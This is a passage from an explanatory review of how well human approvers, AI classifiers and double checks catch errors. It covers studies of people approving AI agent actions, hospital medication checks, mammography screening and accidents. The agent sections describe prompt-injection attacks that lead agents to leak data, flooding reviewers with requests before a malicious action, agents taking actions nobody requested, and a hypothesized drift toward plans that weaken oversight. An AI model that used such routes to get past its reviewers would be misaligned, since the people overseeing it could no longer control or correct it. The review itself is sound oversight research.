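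Effort fell much further in an experiment described by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications for mathematical ability. According to Agarwal and colleagues, more precise AI advice cut the recruiters' effort by nearly 40%, and they made better decisions with a less precise AI. This fits Karau and Williams's prediction that people put in less effort when they work with a better partner. People in the fact-checking experiment also put in less effort, but not enough to outweigh the benefit of better advice.

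### When machine support improves checking

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues studied twelve radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) reports that, with AI support, the radiologists' ratings separated cancers from healthy cases more accurately, and they spent more time looking at the lesions. Average reading time didn't clearly change, and neither did the shares of cancers and healthy cases they classified correctly.

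People can also be more critical of a machine than of a colleague. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when a mistaken first verdict came from the AI instead of a radiologist. They also corrected the first reader more often when they knew who had made the first reading (19.1% of cases) than when they didn't (13.6%). But the extra scrutiny mostly removed the AI's false alarms and did little to catch cancers it had missed. Second readers also rejected 13 correctly marked cancers, all marked by the AI. Final accuracy was lower after an AI reading (80.8%) than after a radiologist's (85.0%), because the AI had raised more false alarms.

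Accurate advice does not guarantee better decisions either. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people fact-checks from a language model that correctly identified 90% of false political headlines. People became no better at telling true headlines from false ones, although fact-checks written by humans did help.

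These studies mostly measure how well the person and the machine perform together across all cases. In a stack of vetoes, however, the approver adds safety only by catching what the AI judge has let through, and the study by Taib and colleagues found the largest loss on those cases. AI support can therefore raise a person's overall accuracy while making them less useful as a second veto.

### Who feels responsible

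Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested whether people feel less responsible when an AI narrows their choices. They analysed data from 274 participants who supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as a broken camera or bad weather. Each time, the screen listed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. The AI left all six actions available to one group, and only four, two or one to the others. In the first nine emergencies, the AI always left the correct action available. In the last, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated who was responsible.

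People with a single option felt much less responsible for the crash than the others did, and less able to have prevented or foreseen it. But people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six, so felt responsibility dropped only when no real choice remained. People with one option could still reject it, but that could not save the drone, and they rejected it in only 22 of about 700 decisions.

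When people overseeing the system felt less responsible, they did not appear to hold anyone else more responsible. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups, and ratings of the AI's responsibility differed only slightly, between people with one option and people with six. Faas and colleagues did not test why, but one likely reason is that participants rated each party on a separate seven-point scale, so the scores did not have to add up to a fixed total. Someone could decide "I could not have prevented this" without deciding that the developer did anything worse.

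People with one option also decided faster and more accurately, but the human supervisor contributed almost nothing to that improvement because the AI had already removed every wrong answer. An approver of agent actions usually has more control, since refusing a deletion prevents it, so the choice is closer to the two-option condition, where people retained responsibility. It would resemble the one-option condition if the approver could refuse in theory but not in practice, for example if refusing stopped the agent and the approver had no other way to finish the job.

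Sharing a task with an AI can even increase felt responsibility. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 people in total considered a harmful mistake by a bank's two-member lending team, such as rejecting applicants from a protected group. The scenarios did not reveal which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, people assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility to a human member whose partner was an AI than to one whose partner was human, even when they imagined themselves as that member. They apparently saw the AI as less free to act differently.

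That is evidence against a simple version of diffusion of responsibility, in which an AI partner relieves people of blame just as a human partner would. But participants judged an imagined mistake after the fact, so the studies don't show that people would check more carefully beforehand.

### Where the three measures come apart

The experiments contain several cases in which responsibility, effort and accuracy moved separately:

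| Comparison | Felt responsibility | Effort | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting boards after a robot instead of alone (Cymek and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change in time or area searched | Fewer of the robot's misses found |
| Reading mammograms with AI marks instead of without (Taib and colleagues) | Not measured | Slightly fewer fixations on cancers the AI missed | Far fewer of those cancers found |
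| Seeing the AI's rating of a statement (Agarwal and colleagues) | Not measured | 8% to 11% lower | 3.5 points higher |
| Having one option instead of several (Faas and colleagues) | Lower | Faster decisions | Higher |

In the circuit-board experiment, people working after the robot felt responsible but still found fewer of its misses. This result is the most troubling for companies that hope to solve the problem by making approvers feel accountable. RSNA reports that Gommers gives similar advice for radiologists. The participants' own reports and search records did not reveal the difference, and the experimenters could see it only because they knew where the robot's five misses were.

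## Studies and usage data on people approving agent actions

Approving an AI agent's actions differs from inspecting mammograms or circuit boards. The requests arrive while the person is busy with something else, nearly all of them are harmless, and a dangerous one can look routine. In 2026, several groups studied people handling such requests. The largest study found that people missed most dangerous commands, and smaller ones suggest that whether people catch them depends partly on what the approver can see.

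### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested human approval before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the request did no damage.

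The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's AI classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose customer database is at risk. However, people who know they are being evaluated are probably more careful than usual, which would make their results better than in everyday approval. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome. It does not list the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was. It also does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier stopped in this test, which matters because a layer that refused everything would have scored 100%.

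The result reflects how people typically approve actions, and a careful approver could do much better. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it called the classifier a substantial improvement for people who had turned permission checks off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. An approver would beat the classifier on the swapped commands by missing fewer than 11% of them.

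### What a person would add to the classifier

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. Together with the totals, these figures give the full overlap:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
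| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a person reviewed every command the classifier allowed and did as well as the testers, they would catch 6 of the classifier's 116 misses, or about 5%. This would raise the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Because the estimate is based on only six catches, the person's true catch rate on these commands could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

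The testers caught 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only six of the 116 it missed. If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those misses. Chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 200 if all 1,053 cases were independent, but the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same command. One likely explanation is that some commands were hard for both the testers and the classifier to recognise, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

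The testers added little mostly because they caught few dangerous commands of any kind, and correlation with the classifier was a smaller factor. A completely independent person with the testers' 13.6% catch rate would raise the combined catch rate only to 90.5%, while a person who caught 60% of the classifier's misses would raise it to 95.6%.

The extra protection would also take a lot of work. If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, as in the earlier examples, the person would have to review about 175,000 actions for each additional dangerous action caught, compared with about 7,400 per catch for a tester with no classifier.

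Improving the classifier may be a better use of that effort. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks and recommended changes. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. That five-point gain is much larger than the 0.6 points a typical tester would add, though the two are not directly comparable because Apollo's attacks differ from the testers' commands.

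All of these estimates assume that a person would be as careful with the classifier in place as the testers were without it. People might be less careful if they trusted the classifier to catch everything. The study cannot show whether that would happen, because the testers were not told that anything else was checking the commands.

### Fatigue explains only part of the problem

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but they may also have learned from dozens of harmless requests that there was little reason to read the next one. People who reached 50 requests may also have been quicker to approve from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

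Even early in a session, people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. If that miss rate had held for every tester throughout, about 870 of the 1,053 commands would still have gone through. Shorter sessions and regular breaks may help, but they would not make this kind of approval a strong check.

A decline like this can still change how many actions a company should send to people. Suppose an agent proposes ten dangerous actions in a long session. If a filter escalated eight of them, and few enough requests overall that the approver still caught 17% of the dangerous ones, the approver would stop 1.4 on average. If the company escalated everything, the approver would see all ten but catch only 5%, or 0.5 on average.

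Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found the same pattern in a model of a reviewer who tires as requests increase. In the model, safety rises and then falls as the system escalates more actions, and an attacker can exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests before proposing a malicious action. Because the model assumes that reviewers tire, it is not separate evidence that they do. Turan also found that reviewers agreed only moderately on which of 125 agent actions were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some apparent misses in everyday approval may therefore be differences of opinion, though this is less likely for commands chosen to be clearly dangerous.

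### What approval rates can show

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% it reported when it introduced auto mode. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click through requests without reading them.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how well users catch dangerous requests. If 10 requests in 10,000 were dangerous, a perfect approver would approve 99.9% of all requests. The 3% of requests that users reject could include most of the dangerous ones or almost none.

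Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so people do push back in some situations. But they often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous actions. Plans also arrive less often than commands and explain what the agent intends to do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, notes that most permission requests in current products show only the raw command on a single line, which gives the approver very little information for a decision.

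Such a command can be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 31 of these, the request did not show what the command would do to the files. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" means approving whatever that script contains. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, so no one reviewed the action at all. (Some reports involved both problems.)

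Many Claude Code users have also removed much of the human check. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without an approval request. It says 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. A company that counts its developers as an approval layer should check how many of them still receive the requests.

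A developer who approves actions quickly may still be supervising the agent in other ways. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) conducted 18 interviews and surveyed 115 practitioners. They found that people adjusted their scrutiny to the importance of the task, the consequences of the action, their trust in the agent and the time they had. Someone who approves every edit and then reads all the changes may be working sensibly, but reviewing afterwards doesn't help with a deletion that nobody can undo.

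### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and, separately, how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

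Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at severity level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, and ten in each did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto-mode sessions, the shares would be about 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. This could happen if blocked attempts in auto mode often triggered a flag without causing harm.

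Users also chose their own mode. People working on live systems may have preferred manual approval because mistakes there do more damage, which would make manual mode look worse. The bias could also run the other way, because auto mode encourages longer runs, which give an agent more chances to do harm. Even in manual mode, a person may not have approved the harmful command, because the user's allow rules may have let it run without a request. Auto mode suspends the broadest of those rules. The comparison is therefore consistent with the tester study, but it can't show how much harm the classifier prevented.

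A controlled test gives clearer evidence that an added automated reviewer can help. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) succeeded when the agent had full access, and 42 (5.83%) succeeded when it ran with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. Full access removes both the reviewer and Codex's sandbox, so the sandbox may account for part of the difference. The attackers had not designed their attacks to get past this reviewer, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

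### Giving the approver better evidence

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated office to study requests that look harmless unless the approver knows what happened earlier. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

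They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on malicious requests.

| What the approver saw | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
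| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary seemed to help further, but after adjustment the difference between the last two screens could have been due to chance.

Even with the short description, people stopped 45% of malicious requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's study. The two studies used different commands and participants. These volunteers also had no other work to do, made only a dozen decisions, and saw a malicious request about half the time, so they had good reason to be suspicious. The 24.2% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for a developer who sees a hundred harmless requests a day.

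False alarms would also matter more in ordinary work. With the best screen, people refused about 14% of harmless requests. If they did the same when only 10 actions in 10,000 were dangerous, they would stop about eight of the 10 dangerous actions and about 1,400 harmless ones. They would probably become less suspicious, though, and so refuse fewer harmless actions but let more dangerous ones through.

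A summary can also make the approver depend on the software that writes it. In the experiment, the summaries were always correct. When Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues separately tested the monitor that produces the evidence for the summaries, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. An approver who relied on the summary could easily miss the same violations the monitor missed. The screen links each summary to the recorded events, but this reduces the risk only if the approver opens them and the record is complete.

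In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants supervised agents on live websites using four strategies. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not improve people's ability to correct such actions as much once they became visible. Reviewing a plan may therefore work better for preventing dangerous proposals than as a substitute for checking them.

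### Checking code that has already passed a test

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of people who reviewed an agent's finished work after an automated check had passed it. The study shows how people search for mistakes that an earlier check missed, though it does not cover approving actions before they run.

The 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a mistake that the automated check detected in two, and contained a mistake that the check missed in two. The code had to pass the check before participants could hand it over, but they were warned in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

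They found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes with usable results (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, where they missed the mistake or failed to fix it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check, but often their extra checks could not have exposed the mistake. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero and would not be. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the mistake, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

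As in the circuit-board experiment, visible checking was a poor indicator of what people caught. Time spent on the task was a better one here. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though finding a problem may itself make a task take longer.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had failed its check, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the mistake. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from six people. Overall success rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after people had seen how their earlier work performed. Feedback may have helped, as it did in Cymek's experiments on shared checks, but practice could also explain the improvement. One participant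 said the results made them suspect that the tasks contained traps.

The participants were far better at catching mistakes the automated check had missed than Anthropic's testers were at catching those the classifier had missed. They spent minutes on each task instead of glancing at a command, and a third of their tasks contained a hidden mistake. The study had no group without an automated check, so it can't show whether a passing result made people less careful. One participant did describe assuming the code was correct once the tests had passed.

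### Whether agents make people worse at overseeing them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem lies in how companies design and deploy agents. An agent's user must do their own work while judging a fast stream of commands, plans and explanations. Because the agent does most of the work, the user gradually loses track of what it is doing and gets less practice at the skills needed to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". This applies what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

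Mitchell and colleagues also hypothesize a feedback loop in which tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If a developer treats those approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to produce more such plans, which users then examine even less. This could happen without anyone intending to weaken oversight, though they do not show that it has happened in a deployed agent.

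They propose remedies such as having approvers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, planting known errors to test whether approvers notice them, enforcing breaks, and having people regularly do the work without AI. They acknowledge that monitoring approvers is a form of workplace surveillance and that a company could misuse the data to rate employees.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. They say that better explanations and logs would help but wouldn't solve the problem, because explanations can themselves be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and no interface can make up for an exhausting schedule or a lack of expertise.

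The evidence supports some parts of this argument better than others. Tests of approval screens by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues show that design can greatly affect what people catch. The testers did worse as a session went on, which fits the claim about fatigue, but a single session cannot show that people lose skills over months. Mitchell and colleagues base that claim mostly on research into other kinds of automation, studies of AI use in general, and users' own reports.

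Drawing partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that companies often make users answerable for an agent without giving them the knowledge, visibility or control to supervise it. Users then take the blame for failures that others were better placed to prevent. This suggests that making approvers more accountable will achieve little if approval requests don't contain the evidence they need.

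Another remedy Mitchell and colleagues suggest is having a second person review consequential actions. Their argument does not cover how approvers respond to knowing about each other, which would partly determine whether the second review helps.

### Approvers who know about another check

No published experiment appears to isolate this effect in people who approve agent actions. Such an experiment would show all participants the same requests and vary only whether they believed another person or an AI judge was also checking them.

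*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the closest comparison. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

One group decided on every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. The first group approved 40.3% of the unrequested actions, and the second approved 46.1%. The second group's rate was higher for six of the seven.

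Diffusion of responsibility or complacency would produce a gap in this direction. Fatigue might do the opposite, since the second group had fewer decisions to make. But the gap is small, and Yan did not test it. Even if every decision had been independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time, and decisions by the same person are not independent. The two groups also saw different sequences of requests. The result therefore does not show that the model's involvement made people less careful.

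A third group set rules in advance for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing whether to always allow the action, never allow it, or be asked each time. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 cases, and then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that came up. They may have felt safer because they had already set rules. However, anyone who chose "never" for a type of action received no requests about it, so the people still making decisions were probably more willing to approve. All three groups reported a high sense of control, although the group that set rules stopped the fewest unrequested actions.

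One experiment, reported in *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (2026), tested an AI security scanner both as the only check and as part of a chain. The scanner blocked a suspicious change 41% of the time when it was the only check and 30% of the time when it was part of a chain, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A direct test on people would be simple to design but would need many participants. Knowing about a classifier might reduce the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers by a quarter, about the drop in Cymek's experiments with human partners. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that size, a study with one dangerous command per person would need roughly 1,400 people in each group. Showing each person several dangerous commands would reduce that number but might make them more alert.

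## Records of double checks in hospitals, screening, code review and accidents

In a laboratory experiment, the researchers make sure the second check happens as planned. Hospitals have required two-person checks for decades, but usually nobody watches how staff carry them out. Unlike laboratory experiments, studies of real wards can therefore show how often people follow the rule.

### Medication checks on children's wards

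In many hospitals, two nurses must check a medicine before a child receives it. In an independent, or blinded, check, each nurse works out the drug and dose without hearing the other's answer. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, such as the drug and dose.

In 2016, researchers shadowed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney and recorded how they prepared, checked and gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer then compared the records with the patients' charts to find errors, without knowing which doses a second nurse had checked.

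Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses, but the nurses did one for 36 (1%). They did a primed check for 92.5% and an incomplete check or none for 6.5%. The nurses may have followed the rule more closely than usual, because the written policy stressed independence and included a flow chart, and they knew that someone was watching.

On these doses, the second nurse made no measurable difference to the error rate, which was 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. The rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, and most of the errors could have caused only minor harm.

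Only 231 of the doses lacked a full double check, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Its results are compatible with double checks preventing up to about a quarter of faulty doses, but not half. Some errors, such as giving an injection too quickly, also happen too late for a check to catch.

The results were better when nurses chose to ask for a check. Policy left double-checking optional for another 1,577 doses. The 416 doses that nurses double-checked had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often, and may have done so when they were unsure. A colleague may also check more carefully when asked about a real doubt than when asked to sign for the twentieth dose of the shift. The researchers adjusted for experience and workload, but nurses decided which doses to double-check, so the checks may not explain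 the difference. If they do, preventing one error took about 70 minutes of a second nurse's time.

The mandatory checks cost far more. Each took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, and the researchers estimated that together they took 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital, or about A$2.7 million a year.

Independent checks are more common in some hospitals. *Paediatric nurses' adherence to the double-checking process during medication administration* (Alsulami, Choonara and Conroy, 2014) found that nurses in a British children's hospital independently double-checked about 30% of dose calculations. That figure covers one step, while the Sydney researchers counted a check as independent only if every step they could observe was done independently.

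The Sydney study provides little evidence about independent checks because the nurses made too few of them. It shows that staff may do primed checks even when an organization requires independent ones, and that primed checks may add little.

Other research on medication checks gives mixed results. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies. According to Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, only three of these were of good quality, and only one of those three linked double checks to fewer errors. An older comparison cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one, but the researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients.

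### How a second nurse misses an error

In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, researchers watched clinical teams treat simulated emergencies in children. Twenty-nine errors were present at the double check and could still have been stopped, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses had checked the faulty step together without noticing the mistake.

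Another simulation randomly assigned 43 pairs of intensive-care and emergency nurses to single or double checks and planted errors for them to find. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs found the errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. If double checks made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. In some of the 14 double-checking pairs that missed the errors, the first nurse voiced a concern and the second wrongly reassured or hurried them, much as the officials in Schikora's bribery experiment talked each other out of refusing.

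Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or weaken double checks. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, a lack of available colleagues and the belief that a dose was low-risk. They also cite research suggesting that junior nurses hesitate to question senior ones and that it may be unclear which of the two checkers is responsible. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems that record each check made nurses follow the double-check rule more often, though few studies had evaluated these measures well.

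Hospitals often measure compliance by counting second signatures, which don't show whether the second nurse worked independently. An approval log has the same weakness. None of the ward studies measured effort directly, so they can't show how much of the problem comes from diffusion of responsibility and how much from hearing the first nurse's answer.

### Two radiologists, or one and an AI

Breast screening provides better evidence about misses, because a cancer that every reader overlooks is usually found later. Doctors call a cancer diagnosed between two screening rounds an interval cancer. Some of these were too small to see at screening or had not yet formed, so not all are misses. But counting them gives a screening programme information about misses that most approval stacks lack.

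In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference may settle doubtful cases, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that German screening still detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. If the two readers' misses were independent, each would have to miss about 55% of cancers to produce that result. More likely, many of the missed cancers were hard or impossible for anyone to see, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

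Studies comparing two readers with one have had mixed results. In Cymek's summary, some found that a second reader slightly increased the number of cancers detected, another found no difference, and another concluded that the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected. In practice, hiding the first reader's verdict from the second led to marginally more detected cancers and slightly more false alarms, broadly in line with Cymek's laboratory simulations.

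Recent trials have used AI to replace or support one of the readers. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, an AI and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and the AI alone found 2% fewer, so adding a radiologist to the AI raised the number found by about 6%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, describes both arrangements as non-inferior to two radiologists, meaning that the trial ruled out a drop larger than a limit set in advance. The trial also tested the AI as a third reader whose results the radiologists did not see, and the three together did better than two radiologists.

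The MASAI trial, also in Sweden, randomly assigned 105,915 women to ordinary double reading or to a system in which an AI rated the cancer risk of each mammogram. In the AI group, one radiologist read each of the lower-risk mammograms, about 90% of the total, and two read each of the riskiest. The radiologists could see the AI's findings. Screening with the AI system found 14 more cancers per 10,000 women than ordinary double reading and cut the reading workload by 44%.

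The table compares MASAI with three studies that did not randomise women. The figures for Denmark and for PRAIM, a study of German screening, come from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

| Study | Usual reading | Cancers per 1,000, usual reading | Cancers per 1,000, with AI | False alarms or recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Two readers | 5.0 | 6.4 | No significant rise in false alarms |
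| Danish screening | Two readers | 7.0 | 8.2 | False alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% |
| PRAIM, Germany | Two readers | 5.7 | 6.7 | Recalls 3.83% without AI, 3.74% with it |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | One reader | 5.0 | 5.7 | No significant change in recalls |

In MASAI's interim results, covering the first 80,033 women, 1.5% of each group had a false alarm, as *Augmentation or erosion?* reports.

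MASAI seems to conflict with the experiment by Taib and colleagues, in which radiologists found far fewer of the cancers that an AI had missed when they could see its marks. Both results can be true, because an AI may help radiologists find more cancers than it leads them to overlook. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that interval cancers were 12% rarer in MASAI's AI group, which supports this explanation, though the difference could be due to chance. The share of all cancers that screening caught was also 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and healthy women got the all-clear no less often.

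MASAI changed both who read each image and what they could see, so its gain can't be credited to either change alone. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, including those the AI rated as safe, which is a safeguard many approval stacks don't have. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, the user normally doesn't review the actions the classifier allows.

### Naming one code reviewer

Software developers usually ask colleagues to review a change before it goes into the product. If a developer sends the request to a whole team, each member may wait for someone else to take it.

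Meta suspected that this bystander effect was delaying reviews and ran a randomised trial in spring 2023 with about 12,500 developers. When a developer in the test group requested a review only from a team, Meta's software also assigned a suitable person by name. Those developers got their reviews considerably sooner.

The trial measured review speed but didn't count defects. Named reviewers might start earlier and read just as carefully, or they might hurry to clear the request. The result fits Darley and Latané's finding that witnesses respond more slowly when they believe others are present. But naming a reviewer only determines who should pick up the request, not how closely that person reads the change.

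For agent approvals, this suggests assigning each request to one person instead of leaving it in a shared queue. The benefit may be mostly convenience, since a stopped agent does no damage. But delay becomes a safety problem if it leads people to turn approvals off.

### Planted test images

Airport baggage screeners almost never see a real weapon, and people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Many X-ray machines therefore use threat image projection, in which software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener learns that the weapon was fake after responding. Cymek explains that this is meant to make threats seem more common, so that screeners find more of the real ones.

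The planted images also let the airport measure each screener's performance, because it knows how many the screener should have found. It can't do this from ordinary work, since nobody knows how many real weapons got through.

A company could test approvers in the same way by planting dangerous requests that do nothing if approved. Anthropic's tester study used this method, with only one planted command per person. Measuring an individual approver's catch rate precisely would take a while. Suppose an approver handles 1,000 requests a month and ten of them are planted. If the approver catches six, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. After a year, 72 catches out of 120 would narrow the range to between 51% and 69%. Combining several approvers' results would give a group average much sooner.

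The choice of planted actions matters as much as their frequency. If they are too easy to spot, the approver's score will be too high. To measure what a person adds behind an AI judge, the company should plant actions that the judge has missed. It could also measure the joint miss rate directly by sending planted actions through the whole stack and counting how many get past every layer.

Planted tests also have drawbacks. Approvers who expect traps may refuse more harmless requests, and they may learn to recognise the fakes instead of real dangers. A screener who is good at finding familiar guns may still miss a weapon unlike any in the image library.

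### Three accidents

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighter pilots had to identify the aircraft by sight before firing. The lead pilot flew past, mistook them for Hinds, Soviet-built helicopters that Iraq used, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman also flew past and radioed that he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot took this as confirmation that they were Hinds.

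The wingman later testified that he had not identified the helicopters as either friendly or hostile. He had expected to see Hinds because of the leader's mistaken call, and he saw nothing to contradict it. So the leader relied on a confirmation that the wingman had not meant to give. The crew of a radar plane, who were supposed to keep track of friendly aircraft in the area, didn't warn the pilots either.

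The check was primed and the answer was ambiguous, because "I see them" and "I have identified them" sounded alike to someone who expected agreement. Clicking "approve" can be just as ambiguous if one approver means "I have read this script" and another means "I have no objection".

The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 because its backup unit had the same software flaw as the active one. The two units, which measured the rocket's motion, were identical and ran software from the older Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight, a number related to horizontal speed became too large for the space the software had set aside for it, which could not happen on Ariane 4 because it followed a different path. The backup shut down first, and the active unit shut down a fraction of a second later for the same reason. The main computer then treated the active unit's error data as flight data and steered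 the rocket so sharply that it broke up.

The engineers had prepared for random hardware faults, where it makes sense to shut down the faulty unit and switch to the other. But a design fault is present in both units. Running the same AI judge twice on the same request carries a similar risk.

British Airways Flight 9 had a different kind of common-mode failure. In 1982, the Boeing 747 flew at night into ash from an Indonesian volcano, and all four engines stopped. The weather radar had given no warning because it detects moisture and the ash was dry. The plane glided out of the cloud, the crew restarted the engines, and everyone survived.

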